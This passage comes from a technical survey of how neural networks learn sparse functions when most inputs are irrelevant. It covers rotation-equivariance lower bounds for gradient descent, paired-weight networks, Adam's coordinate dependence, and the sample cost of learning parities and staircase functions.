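*Minimax Theory of Likelihood-Based Deep Learning for Speckle Regression* (2026) studies a different kind of noise, which occurs in radar and ultrasound images. The response is f(x) multiplied by a standard normal variable, plus ordinary noise. Its average is therefore zero at every x, and only its variance contains information about f. The network uses a selection matrix like FAST-NN's, and the true function is

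f(x) = 1 + x₁ + log(x₂ + 0.5) + cos(x₃) + (x₄x₅)² + x₆⁶.

With 4,000 observations and 400 inputs, the selection weights distinguished the six active inputs from the rest, more clearly when the part of f that varies with x was ten times larger. But these weights are averages over 200 repetitions, so they do not show how often a single fitted network ranks the six inputs correctly. The study also has only a tenth as many inputs as observations, so it does not test the case where inputs outnumber observations (d > n).

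The study does not report the prediction error with 400 inputs. It also trained networks on the six active inputs alone, with the same f and n = 4,000, so comparing the errors in the two experiments would have given an estimate of how much the 394 inactive inputs increase the error.

The settings here also differ from the theory. With constants set to one, the theorem requires τ below 10^(−15), while the simulation uses 0.001. The entries of the selection matrix start as random values with a standard deviation of 0.01, so only about 8 per cent begin in the range where the penalty has a slope. The active inputs still received the largest weights, which suggests that much of the selection came from fitting the responses rather than from the penalty.

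### Mixed results for other networks

*Ensembled sparse-input hierarchical networks for high-dimensional datasets* (2020) starts with a dense network and adds two changes, one at a time. The first is a filter layer with a penalty that encourages dropping inputs. The second is ensembling, which averages the predictions of several networks. With 600 or 3,000 observations, both changes lowered the test error in all four simulation settings.

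Ensembling helped the dense network most. Averaging mainly removes errors that vary from one fitted network to the next, so some of the dense network's extra error must have come from this variation. Analysts can therefore reduce a dense network's error somewhat without selecting inputs.

An experiment in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* (2025) shows that irrelevant inputs can make estimates less accurate even when d is far below n. With binary responses and n = 700, the mean absolute error of the estimated function was 0.23 with seven inputs, 0.28 with ten and 0.55 with 20. Each added input increased the error by an average of about 0.017 up to ten inputs and about 0.027 beyond that, which is much faster than logarithmic growth. Increasing n to 2,000 reduced the error with 20 inputs.

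This result covers only three values of d, and binary responses contain less information than numerical ones. Even so, the network clearly did not adapt well to a modest number of additional inputs.

Gradient training does much better in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022), which includes classification experiments with 100, 500 and 2,000 inputs. With 100 inputs, the trained network classified all test cases correctly, while two methods that do not learn new first-layer features reached 81.5 and 78.3 per cent accuracy. The network kept its advantage with 2,000 inputs. After only two training steps, its first-layer weights pointed almost exactly in the directions that matter for the label.

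That success depended on the distribution of the inputs. When the inputs lacked the structure the theory assumes, the network's accuracy at d = 100 was 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. The experiments also compare the network with methods that cannot learn features, not with an oracle. They show that gradient training can succeed with many inputs, but they do not measure how much inactive inputs worsen the network's performance.

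### A network trained in advance on other tables

TabPFN is a network trained once, on millions of synthetic tables. To analyse a new table, it takes in the labelled rows together with the unlabelled ones and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) tested how well it performs binary classification when some inputs are irrelevant.

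The simulations used 1,500 labelled rows and two informative inputs, with random inputs added to bring the total to as many as 512. Accuracy was measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. It was 0.974 with eight inputs and remained high and stable up to 512. The two informative inputs always received the most attention, a measure of how strongly the network draws on each input.

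In a second test, Hu and Ghelichi kept the total number of inputs at 512 and replaced up to 128 of the others with nonlinear transformations of the two informative ones. Accuracy remained high, but some transformed inputs received more attention than an original. TabPFN could therefore predict well without clearly identifying the original two inputs.

These results are favourable, but the test is not very demanding. With s = 2, d = 512 and n = 1,500, the minimax search term is only about 0.007 with constants set to one, so a good selection method should also lose little accuracy. Hu and Ghelichi did not compare TabPFN with an oracle or any other method. ROC-AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases, so it can stay stable while the predicted probabilities get worse.

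TabPFN may also be robust for a different reason than the other networks. The synthetic tables used to train it include uninformative inputs, so it may have learned that many inputs are irrelevant. Hu and Ghelichi propose this explanation but note that testing it would require training comparable models on different synthetic data. Either way, the experiment does not show that a network trained from scratch on 1,500 rows would ignore 510 irrelevant inputs.

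### What the designs leave open

The table compares the main designs. "Plain" and "oracle" refer to networks, and n is the number of training observations.

| Study | d | n | What f depends on | Plain | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Simon, growth with d | 25 to 400 | 200 | 6 inputs | No | No |
| Feng and Simon, comparison of methods | 50 and 1,000 | Varied | 6 inputs | Yes | Yes |
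| Fan and Gu, first experiment | 100 to 4,000 | 500 | 5 factors | Yes | Yes |
| Fan and Gu, second experiment | 100 to 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 factors and 5 inputs | No | Yes |
| *Sparse deep neural networks for nonparametric estimation in high-dimensional sparse regression* | 100 | 50 to 100 | 5 inputs | No | No |
| *Minimax Theory of Likelihood-Based Deep Learning for Speckle Regression* | 400 | 4,000 | 6 inputs | No | No |
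| Hu and Ghelichi, random inputs | 4 to 512 | 1,500 | 2 inputs | No | No |

None of these designs varies s with d fixed, so they provide no evidence on how quickly a network's error grows with the number of active inputs. Only Feng and Simon's comparison with 1,000 inputs tests a plain network on a sparse f in high dimensions.

Most of the sparse designs also use independent inputs, whereas real genes are correlated. *Consistent Sparse Deep Learning* (2021) instead uses inputs of the form x_j = (e + z_j)/√2, where e is common to all inputs and z_j is specific to input j, so every pair has a correlation of about 0.5. It compares several methods on this design, including the sparse-input network and dropout.

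Such correlation can make prediction easier but selection harder. Averaging many inputs gives an estimate of e, which accounts for half the variance of every active input. A network that spreads its weights over all the inputs can therefore predict part of the response without identifying the active inputs. Results for independent inputs may understate how well plain networks predict with correlated data and overstate how well selection methods identify the active inputs.

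The poor results for plain networks may also depend on how the researchers tuned them. Fan and Gu gave all their networks four layers of 300 units and the same learning rate. With 1,000 inputs, the plain network has 300,000 first-layer weights for 500 observations, and a narrower network or one with a ridge penalty might have done better. Feng and Simon tuned a ridge penalty by cross-validation and their plain network still did poorly, so bad tuning is a less likely explanation for their result. However, they considered only one hidden layer for the plain network and up to three for the sparse-input network.

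Most of the networks were also small. Feng and Simon's sparse-input networks had at most 15 units per layer in the comparison, and the speckle study used 50, so we can learn little from these experiments about very wide networks, which can fit the training data in many different ways. The number of repetitions is a smaller concern, because Feng and Simon's 20 runs are enough to establish large differences between methods, though not to rank methods with similar errors.

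A more serious limitation is the choice of f. The functions are mostly smooth, and most of their active inputs change the average response on their own. This makes the inputs easier to find, because a network can detect each one before it has learned how they interact. An exception is x₆ in Feng and Simon's function of 1,000 inputs, which appears only in a term multiplied by x₅ − x₁, a difference that averages to zero. But x₆ contributes only about 0.003 to the variance of f, so missing it barely increases a network's error.

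Fan and Gu's nonlinear function is a more informative exception. Two of its five individually relevant inputs, u₂ and u₃, matter only through their product, so neither has much effect on the average response alone. In the one trial they show in detail, with d = 1,000, FAST-NN missed exactly these two inputs. Fan and Gu attribute this to weak signals, and each input does contribute only about a tenth as much to the variance of f as u₅, which has an effect of its own. It is unclear from this trial whether FAST-NN missed them because their effect is small or because they matter only in combination. An experiment could separate these explanations by making the product term larger while keeping the individual effects near zero.

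## Limits on training that treats all input directions alike

In Feng and Simon's simulation with 1,000 inputs, the plain network did poorly even with a tuned ridge penalty. This is partly because gradient descent on a fully connected network treats all input directions alike. If we rotate all the input vectors, the fitted function rotates with them. Training therefore doesn't favour functions of a few inputs over functions of a few arbitrary weighted sums of all the inputs. Finding the right weighted sum takes far more observations than finding the right input.

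### Why gradient descent is rotation equivariant

Rotating the inputs means replacing every input vector x by Ux, where U is an orthogonal matrix, one that preserves lengths and angles. A training method is rotation equivariant if its prediction at Ux, after training on rotated data, equals its prediction at x after training on the original data. For a method with random starting weights, the two predictions need only have the same distribution. (Much of the literature calls this property rotation invariance.)

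*A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020) proves the property by induction over the training steps. The first-layer matrix is A, so the hidden units receive Ax. The proof compares an original run, which starts from A₀, with a rotated run, which uses the inputs Ux and starts from A₀Uᵀ. The weights in later layers start at the same values in both runs.

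1. The hidden units in the rotated run receive A₀UᵀUx = A₀x, because UᵀU is the identity matrix. Both runs therefore make the same predictions at the start.
2. For one observation, the gradient of the loss with respect to A is δxᵀ. The vector δ measures how the loss changes with what each hidden unit receives, and it depends on x only through Ax. It is therefore the same in both runs, and the gradient in the rotated run is δ(Ux)ᵀ = δxᵀUᵀ.
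3. After a step of size η, the rotated run has the first-layer matrix (A₀ − ηδxᵀ)Uᵀ = A₁Uᵀ. The updates of the shift constants and later weights depend on x only through Ax, so they are the same in both runs.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later step. After t steps the rotated run has the matrix A_tUᵀ, and its prediction at Ux equals the original prediction at x.

If the entries of A₀ are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, A₀Uᵀ has the same distribution as A₀. A fresh random start on the rotated data therefore gives the same distribution of predictions as the rotated run. The proof holds for networks of any depth and with any form of later layers. It also covers early stopping and a ridge penalty, whose gradient is proportional to A and so rotates with it.

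### Finding a direction and finding a coordinate

Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and y = x₁ exactly. Rotating the inputs does not change their joint distribution. For any unit vector w, some rotation takes the first axis to w and turns the problem into one with the target w·x. A rotation-equivariant method has the same expected error on both problems. Its expected error on x₁ therefore equals its average over all directions w, which cannot be lower than the expected error of the best method for a randomly chosen direction.

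A random direction is hard to find because k observations reveal only the part of w in the span of the k input vectors. On average, this part accounts for k/d of the squared length of w. The remaining part is equally likely to point either way, so the best guess for its contribution to a new response is zero. The expected squared error on a new observation is therefore at least 1 − k/d, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Warmuth and colleagues show that minimum-norm least squares attains this bound.

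In a study with 300 subjects and 20,000 independent, normally distributed gene activities, the bound is 0.985, even if the trait exactly equals the activity of one gene. A method that assumes the trait equals a single gene's activity would need only one subject, because only one of that subject's 20,000 values matches the trait.

The counting argument behind the minimax rate gives the same difference when there is noise. A method needs order log M observations to tell M candidates apart. Identifying one of d coordinates therefore takes order log d observations, while identifying a direction takes order d, because the number of directions that can all be at least 60° apart grows exponentially with d.

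### Ng's comparison of two penalties

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) compares two penalties for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a binary label from a weighted sum of the inputs. The L1 penalty is on the sum of absolute weights, and the L2, or ridge, penalty is on the sum of squared weights. If some weight vector with only s nonzero entries predicts well, logistic regression with the L1 penalty predicts nearly as well, given a number of observations that grows like log d and at most polynomially in s.

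The L2 version is rotation equivariant, as are support vector machines with the usual kernels. Ng proved that for any such method there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether x₁ exceeds a threshold, but the method needs at least order d/ε observations to reach an error rate of ε. This is a worst-case result, since the input distribution in the problem may differ from one method to another.

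Ng also ran simulations with 100 observations and up to 1,000 normally distributed inputs, only one of which was active. The L1 version still had a very low error rate with 1,000 inputs, while the error rate of the L2 version rapidly approached 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The L1 version was also clearly better with three active inputs.

Support vector machines can still work well in very high dimensions if a wide margin separates the classes. Ng explains that performance depends on the ratio of the margin to the length of the input vectors, and that irrelevant inputs make the vectors longer without changing the margin.

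### The Hadamard example

A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix with entries of 1 and −1 whose rows are all at right angles to each other. For d = 4, the rows can be (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Warmuth and colleagues use the d rows as input vectors and one column other than the first as the response, so one input is active and there is no noise. The method trains on k randomly chosen rows, and its error is the average squared loss over all d rows. They prove that every rotation-equivariant method has an expected loss of at least

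1 − k/(d − 1).

The proof rotates the rows until each lies along its own axis. The labels of the k training rows then contain almost no information about the other labels. Because half of all the labels are 1 and half are −1, the training labels determine the average of the unseen ones, but nothing more. The method's best prediction for each unseen row is therefore close to zero, which gives a loss of about 1 per row.

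For d = 1,024 and k = 512, the bound is 1 − 512/1,023, or about 0.4995. Memorising the training rows and predicting zero elsewhere gives 0.5, so a fully connected network of any depth can do almost no better.

Learning a linear function of a fixed transformation of the inputs, as kernel methods do, does not help either. After training on k rows, the weight vectors for all d target columns lie in a space of at most k dimensions. The predictions for all the targets therefore form a matrix of rank at most k, which can capture at most a fraction k/d of a Hadamard matrix, so the loss averaged over the targets is at least 1 − k/d.

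### Networks with paired weights

A small change to a linear network removes the difficulty. Each input passes through a chain of two weights, u_j and v_j, instead of one, so the network predicts Σ_j u_j v_j x_j. It can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but gradient descent finds different solutions. Warmuth and colleagues cite an upper bound of order (log d)/k for its expected loss, which is about 0.0135 in the example with constants set to one.

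The comparison with 0.4995 is not quite fair, because the upper bound applies to inputs between 0 and 1 and to a version of the algorithm that clips its predictions to a fixed range. For a Hadamard problem with entries of 0 and 1, the lower bound is a quarter as large, about 0.125, which is still nine times the upper bound.

Paired weights help because large products grow faster than small ones. The gradient with respect to u_j is v_j times the gradient with respect to the product w_j = u_j v_j, and the gradient with respect to v_j is u_j times that same gradient. If u_j and v_j start out equal, w_j therefore changes at a rate proportional to both its own size and its gradient. In ordinary linear regression, the rate depends only on the gradient.

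Suppose every product starts at 1/d and the gradient pushes the active one upwards with constant strength 1. The active product then grows like e^t/d and reaches 1 at time t = log d. An inactive product with a chance correlation of size γ grows only like e^(γt)/d, so it reaches d^γ/d by then. For n = 1,000 and d = 10,000, γ is of order √(log d/n), or about 0.1, and each inactive product is about 0.00025. The squares of all 9,999 inactive products sum to only about 0.0006. If training continues, the inactive products keep growing and start to fit the noise, so the method depends on stopping early.

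### Noise and larger samples

Without noise, the disadvantage of rotation-equivariant methods disappears once n reaches d, because ordinary least squares then recovers w exactly. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, proved that with noise it persists. Their inputs consist of m copies of a randomly rotated set of d orthogonal vectors, so n = md, and the response is x₁ plus normal noise with variance σ². Every rotation-equivariant method has an expected excess risk of at least

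((d − 1)/d)·σ²/(σ² + m).

When m is large, this lower bound is approximately σ²·d/n. A method that changes large weights faster than small ones, as paired weights do, has an excess risk of order σ²·(log d)/n if it stops early. With 100 times as many observations as inputs (d = 1,024, m = 100) and σ² = 1, the lower bound is about 0.0099. The upper bound for the early-stopped method, including constants, is about 0.0010 with 95 per cent probability, roughly a tenth of the lower bound.

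*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to logistic regression with independent normal inputs and n at least of order d. If the training data contain the exact probability of each label, minimising the loss recovers the weights exactly. If the data contain only labels drawn with those probabilities, the random draw has the same effect as added noise, and every rotation-equivariant method has an excess risk of at least order (d − 1)/n, measured by the logistic loss.

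Ghosh and colleagues state an upper bound on the excess risk of order s·log d/n for paired weights with early stopping. However, their theorem includes an error term that does not shrink as n grows. In their setting, this term adds about 0.004 to the bound, so the theorem establishes the faster rate only while the excess risk is above roughly that level.

The lower bounds still allow some forms of adaptation. An error of order d/n grows linearly with the number of inputs, much more slowly than the exponential growth behind the curse of dimensionality. It exceeds the oracle's error only when d is larger than about n^(s/(2β+s)), which is about 600 inputs for n = 100,000, β = 2 and s = 5. For the best possible methods, log d rather than d must exceed this threshold before their error is larger than the oracle's. With normal inputs, a rotation-equivariant method might therefore match the oracle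 with a few hundred inputs, but not with 20,000.

### Fitting noisy data exactly

When d exceeds n, many models can fit the data exactly. Researchers hope that gradient descent will find a good one without an explicit penalty, an effect known as implicit regularisation. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, because every gradient is a weighted sum of the observed input vectors and the weights therefore stay in their span.

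Fan and Gu show that this minimum-norm fit can be poor even when the responses are pure noise. In their example, the inputs share a fixed number of common factors. When d exceeds n, the excess risk is at least of order 1/n + n/d, compared with at most order 1/n + 1/d for their network on a few weighted averages of the inputs. With constants set to one, these bounds are about 0.5 and 0.003 for n = 500 and d = 1,000.

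The term n/d is small when d is much larger than n, but the fit then misses the signal. For independent standard normal inputs and a target w·x, with w of length one, the expected excess risk of the minimum-norm fit is

(1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n − 1).

The first term is the error from the part of the signal the fit misses, and the second is the error from fitting noise. If σ² = 1, the sum is about 1.5 for n = 500 and d = 1,000. In the genetic example, with 300 subjects and 20,000 genes, it is about 1.0. The fit does no better than predicting zero everywhere in either case.

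Schmidt-Hieber's heuristic argument against exact fits in a one-input network relies on the same selection rule. When the ReLU units are slightly smoothed and only the output weights are trained, stochastic gradient descent reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights. In his scaling, this sum equals the total squared curvature of the fitted function. The fitted function is therefore close to the natural cubic spline, the exact fit with the least total squared curvature.

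This curve passes through every noisy response. Where several neighbouring responses all lie on the same side of f, the curve stays a fixed distance from f on average. If the noise is symmetric, three given neighbours all lie above f with probability 1/8, however large n is, so the average error does not tend to zero.

Schmidt-Hieber only conjectures that the conclusion holds beyond this simplified network. He notes that some other estimators fit noisy data exactly and still converge quickly, so exact fitting does not by itself prevent fast convergence. He does not expect the argument to apply to typical image classification, where very few labels are wrong. Early stopping can avoid the exact fit, but the bounds for rotation-equivariant methods hold at every stopping time.

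### How methods can escape the bounds

A method can avoid these lower bounds only if it distinguishes the input axes from other directions, as an L1 penalty does. The vector (1, 0) has an absolute sum of 1, but rotating it by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), with an absolute sum of 1.41. The L1 penalty is therefore smaller for the sparse vector. A ridge penalty uses the sum of squares, which is 1 for both vectors, so it does not distinguish between them. The group lasso on first-layer columns, the selection matrix in FAST-NN and Schmidt-Hieber's limit on nonzero weights also depend on the axes, so their favourable error bounds do not conflict with the lower bounds.

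Rotating the inputs does not change the set of functions that fully connected networks of a given size can represent. The lower bounds therefore also apply to the empirical risk minimiser in this class, unless it breaks ties between equally good fits in favour of particular axes. So the term proportional to d/n in the standard error bounds for these networks is not just an artefact of the proof.

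Paired weights can also replace the ordinary first-layer weights of a nonlinear network. Warmuth and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. Both versions classified 85 per cent of the test images correctly. When the researchers doubled the number of inputs by adding pixels of random noise, the network with paired weights still reached 85 per cent, but the one with ordinary weights fell to 71 per cent. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because real images do not have a rotation-invariant distribution.

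The advantage depends on the optimiser as well as the network. Natural gradient descent adjusts its steps so that the result does not depend on how the weights are parameterised. It therefore performs the same with paired weights as with ordinary ones, and the lower bounds still apply to it.

The starting weights could also favour the active input. If all the first-layer weights start on that input, the network needs hardly any data, but the analyst would have to know which input is active. Independent uniform starting weights are not exactly rotation invariant, so the proof does not cover them, but they contain no information about which inputs are active.

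The inputs themselves can also reveal useful directions. For example, a rotation-equivariant method can predict from the direction of greatest variance. This method finds the active input immediately if that input has twice the scale of all the others, but it fails if an inactive input has the largest variance.

Rotating independent inputs with uniform or binary distributions changes their joint distribution, so the data also contain information about the original axes. Independent component analysis uses this to recover the axes when there are enough data, and Ng lists it among the preprocessing steps that preserve rotation equivariance. The theorems for normal inputs therefore do not determine how gradient descent behaves with uniform or binary ones. For random inputs of 1 and −1, Warmuth and colleagues (2020) prove a similar bound for linear networks with at most two layers, averaged over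 the possible targets, but only conjecture one for deeper and nonlinear networks.

### Adam and the coordinate system

Most practitioners do not use plain gradient descent. Adam, one of the most popular optimisers, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's past gradients, so the method depends on the coordinate system.

A version of Adam without memory shows why the optimiser's steps depend on the coordinate system. It moves each weight by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. If the downhill direction is (1, 0.1), the step is (1, 1). Rotating the coordinates by 45° turns the downhill direction into about (0.64, 0.78), and the step is again (1, 1). But in the original coordinates, that second step is about (1.41, 0), not (1, 1).

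Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls (2026), in *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations*, proved that the only orthogonal changes of coordinates that leave standard Adam's behaviour the same are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. Gradient descent behaves the same under all orthogonal changes. Their theorem shows that the lower bounds do not cover Adam, but not that Adam learns sparse targets any better.

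DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, found that Adam's dependence on the coordinates can help or harm. They trained networks with one hidden layer to separate two classes using two inputs. In the original coordinates, Adam learned a curved boundary close to the best possible one, while gradient descent learned a straight line. After a rotation of only about 6°, Adam also learned a straight line, which was worse than the one gradient descent learned. The experiment had two inputs, so it does not test whether Adam can find a few active inputs among many. DePavia and colleagues also propose a change of coordinates, estimated from the gradients, that makes Adam rotation equivariant. This could be a disadvantage for sparse targets, because the lower bounds apply to every rotation-equivariant method.

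Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, compared nine optimisers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank three from a limited number of measurements. Singh represented the matrix as a product of two factors, which is unchanged when both factors are rotated together. All four optimisers that respect this symmetry recovered the matrix more accurately than the five that work coordinate by coordinate, including Adam. Rotation preserves a matrix's low rank but generally not a vector's sparsity, so we cannot infer from these results how well each optimiser would recover a sparse vector.

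The most direct evidence on sparse targets is unfavourable to Adam. For noisy linear regression, Warmuth and colleagues (2024) calculated the path of Adagrad, which, like Adam, scales each weight's step separately. Gradient descent moves straight towards the least-squares solution and learns signal and noise at the same rate. Adagrad's path curves away from the sparse target and fits the noise first, and they report the same bias for Adam. The example with the downhill direction (1, 0.1) may explain why. If the small entry comes from a chance correlation with an inactive input, Adam takes as large a step on that input's weight as on the active input's.

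## How gradient training finds the active inputs

With normally distributed inputs, every rotation-equivariant method, including gradient descent, needs at least order d observations to find a single active input. For some functions, order d observations are also enough for ordinary training. For others, the number of observations or training steps grows like a high power of d, although an exhaustive search over all sets of s inputs would need only order s·log d observations. The difference depends mainly on whether training can detect the active inputs one at a time or only in combination.

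### The first gradient step

Suppose that the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, and that the response also has mean zero and variance one. Take a single hidden unit, max(0, w·x − v), with a small outgoing weight, and start it at w = 0 and v = −1. The unit is then switched on for every observation, and the network predicts almost zero everywhere. The first gradient step on the squared error changes the weight w_j in proportion to

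ĉ_j = (1/n)·Σ_i y_i x_ij,

the sample covariance between the response and input x_j.

If x_j is active and has a linear effect of its own, ĉ_j is close to a constant c_j that does not depend on n or d. If x_j is inactive, ĉ_j has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. One inactive input therefore adds little error, but there are d − s of them, and their squared weights add up to about d/n.

With n = 1,000, d = 10,000 and five active inputs that each have a covariance of 0.3 with the response, each active weight is about nine times as large as a typical inactive one (0.3 against 0.032). But the squared active weights sum to only 0.45, while the squared inactive weights sum to about 10. On a new observation, the active inputs therefore contribute about 4 per cent of the variance of w·x, and the unit's output is almost entirely noise. Making the two sums equal would take about 22,000 observations,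 and this number grows in proportion to d. Further steps on the same data do not remove the noise, because the chance correlations with the inactive inputs remain.

Now suppose that the algorithm sets to zero every weight whose ĉ_j is below 0.2 in absolute value. The largest of the 9,995 chance covariances is about √(2·log d/n), or 0.14, so all the inactive weights are set to zero and the five active ones almost certainly stay. With a threshold, the result depends on the largest noise term rather than the sum of squares. A threshold halfway between zero and c_j works once n exceeds about 8·log d/c_j², which is 820 observations for 10,000 inputs and 1,230 for a million.

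Thresholding treats each coordinate separately, so it is not rotation equivariant and the lower bound of order d does not apply. Feng and Simon's shrinking steps, applied after every gradient step, have a similar effect. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, note that truncating the gradient removes a factor of d² from the sample size in one of their theorems, leaving only a logarithmic dependence on d.

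### Shrinkage from minibatch noise

Ordinary training has no threshold, but it may still shrink irrelevant weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of observations. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, argue that the randomness of these batches drives the first-layer weights of irrelevant inputs towards zero.

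In a linear network, each full-batch step multiplies a first-layer weight on an irrelevant input by a factor 1 − α. With minibatches the factor varies, for example from 1 − α + δ on one step to 1 − α − δ on the next. Their product is (1 − α)² − δ², which is smaller than (1 − α)². If α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, two full-batch steps leave 81 per cent of the weight and two minibatch steps leave 80.75 per cent. The extra shrinkage grows with the ratio of the step size η to the batch size b.

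Full-batch gradient descent can also stop shrinking weights too early. Once the later layers no longer use a hidden unit, α is zero and the unit's incoming weights stop changing. The network then ignores the irrelevant input, but the first-layer weights on that input are still nonzero. For networks that pass each input through its own chain of weights, Beneventano and colleagues prove that full-batch descent identifies the support in the first layer with probability below L^(−(d−s)), where L is the depth. With two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, that is less than one in a thousand. Minibatch SGD does zero these weights in the linear version of such networks, provided that noisy labels or a misspecified model keep the weights fluctuating. With two layers, this takes of order b/η² steps, or 320,000 steps for η = 0.01 and b = 32.

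The training method here is standard, but the result is little evidence about prediction with many inactive inputs. In the experiments, networks trained with large and small batches reached similar losses, and only their first-layer weights differed. The theory also defines an irrelevant direction as one with exactly zero covariance with the response in the training data, which excludes the chance covariances of order 1/√n that cause the damage in the calculation above. For ReLU networks, Beneventano and colleagues find that some irrelevant weights can grow during training unless the analyst adds a ridge penalty. Minibatch SGD is also rotation equivariant, so its noise cannot help it beat the lower bounds for rotation-equivariant methods.

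### Parity

The first-step calculation assumed that each active input has a linear effect of its own. A parity function has no such effects. Let every input be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

f(x) = x₁x₂⋯x_s.

Flipping any active input reverses the response, yet each single input is uncorrelated with the response when s is at least 2. Products of fewer than s active inputs are also uncorrelated with it, so finding some of the active inputs gives no detectable improvement until all s are found.

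Few observations are nevertheless enough to determine a parity. With d = 101 and s = 4 there are about 4.1 million possible supports, and each noise-free observation rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so 22 observations leave about one wrong support on average.

Gradient descent does receive a signal, but a weak one. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, work out the first step for a ReLU unit whose weights all start at one. The unit is on when Σ_i x_i ≥ 0, that is, when a majority of the inputs equal 1. The expected step for x_j is therefore the average of

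y·x_j·[1 if the majority is positive, 0 otherwise].

If x_j is active, y·x_j is the product of the other s − 1 active inputs, because x_j² = 1. If x_j is inactive, y·x_j is a product of s + 1 inputs. For even s, the majority's correlation with the shorter product is of order d^(−(s−1)/2), and its correlation with the longer one is smaller by a factor of order d. The active inputs therefore receive slightly larger steps than the inactive ones.

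For d = 101 and s = 4, the expected step has size 0.0004 for an active input and 0.00001 for an inactive one. With n observations, the sampling noise is about 0.7/√n, so it falls to the size of the active signal only at about 3 million observations. Barak and colleagues show that, in general, this first step identifies the active inputs from about d^(s−1) observations, up to logarithmic factors.

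They also trained standard networks on parities with 10 to 30 inputs, of which two to four were active. In every configuration, at least five of 25 runs succeeded within 100,000 steps at one or more learning rates. The error typically stayed near chance for most of the training and then fell abruptly. While the error was flat, the weights moved steadily towards the active inputs. A blind search would sometimes succeed early, but in a million runs on one problem, none finished much faster than the median. On larger problems the exponent of d got worse.

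Their theorem for ReLU networks is further from practice, because it requires starting weights of 1 and −1 and a batch of order d^s observations. The experiments succeeded with ordinary starting weights and even with batches of one observation.

Methods that don't use networks can also need this much computation. In the statistical query model, an algorithm has no access to individual observations. Each query returns the average of some function of x and y, with a small error, much as gradient descent uses averages over a batch. Any such algorithm needs of order d^s queries to learn a parity, because different parities are uncorrelated and one query can reveal only a few of them. Solving linear equations finds a noise-free parity quickly, without using such averages. This method fails when the labels are even slightly noisy, and computer scientists believe that every algorithm then needs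 a number of steps that grows like d raised to a power proportional to s.

### Staircases and leaps

A function can contain the same parity and still be easy to learn, if its other terms lead up to it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare x₁x₂x₃x₄ with the staircase function

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

Both have four active inputs. In the staircase, the term x₁ gives the weight on x₁ a signal of constant size. Once that weight is large, whether a hidden unit is on depends noticeably on x₁. The gradient for the weight on x₂ then contains the average of (x₁x₂)·x₂ = x₁ over the observations where the unit is on, and this average is no longer close to zero. So training finds x₂, and afterwards x₃ and x₄.

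The leap exponent ℓ measures the largest jump that such a sequence requires. For inputs of 1 and −1, f can be written as a sum of products of distinct inputs. When these products are put in some order, each one introduces a certain number of new inputs. The exponent ℓ is the largest of these numbers, for the order that makes this largest number as small as possible. The staircase has ℓ = 1 and the four-way product has ℓ = 4. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the best order introduces one, two and four new inputs, so ℓ = 4.

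Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, for almost all choices of the coefficients, online SGD, which uses a fresh observation at every step, needs about d steps when ℓ = 1 and about d^(ℓ−1) steps when ℓ ≥ 2. Each step updates on the order of d weights, so the total time would be about d^max(ℓ,2). For binary inputs, this matches a lower bound of order d^ℓ on the number of correlational statistical queries, which return only averages of y multiplied by a function of x. For normal inputs, they prove a weaker lower bound of d^(ℓ/2).

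The table applies their results to three functions of six inputs. A fixed kernel method fits a linear function of features chosen before seeing the data. The figures in brackets are for d = 100 with all constants set to one.

| Function | ℓ | Observations, fixed kernel | Observations, online SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | at least d⁶ (10¹²) | d⁵ (10¹⁰) |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | at least d⁶ (10¹²) | d² (10,000) |
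| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | at least d⁶ (10¹²) | d (100) |

If computing time did not matter, on the order of s·log d observations, or about 28, would be enough in every row. Therefore, d, s and n alone are not enough to predict whether a trained network will adapt to the active inputs.

The evidence for the conjecture is partly experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units and 100 inputs on x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄, updating both layers together with a constant step size, as in standard training. The error fell in stages separated by long plateaus. The first drop came after roughly d steps and the next three after roughly d³, d³ and d⁴ more, which matches the conjecture for leaps of one, four, four and five. Their proof covers only some functions of normally distributed inputs, and it applies to a modified algorithm that trains one layer at a time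 and limits the size of each first-layer weight.

All these counts are for training that uses each observation once. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about d^max(ℓ/2,1) observations are enough if training passes over the same data repeatedly.

### Why fixed features do worse

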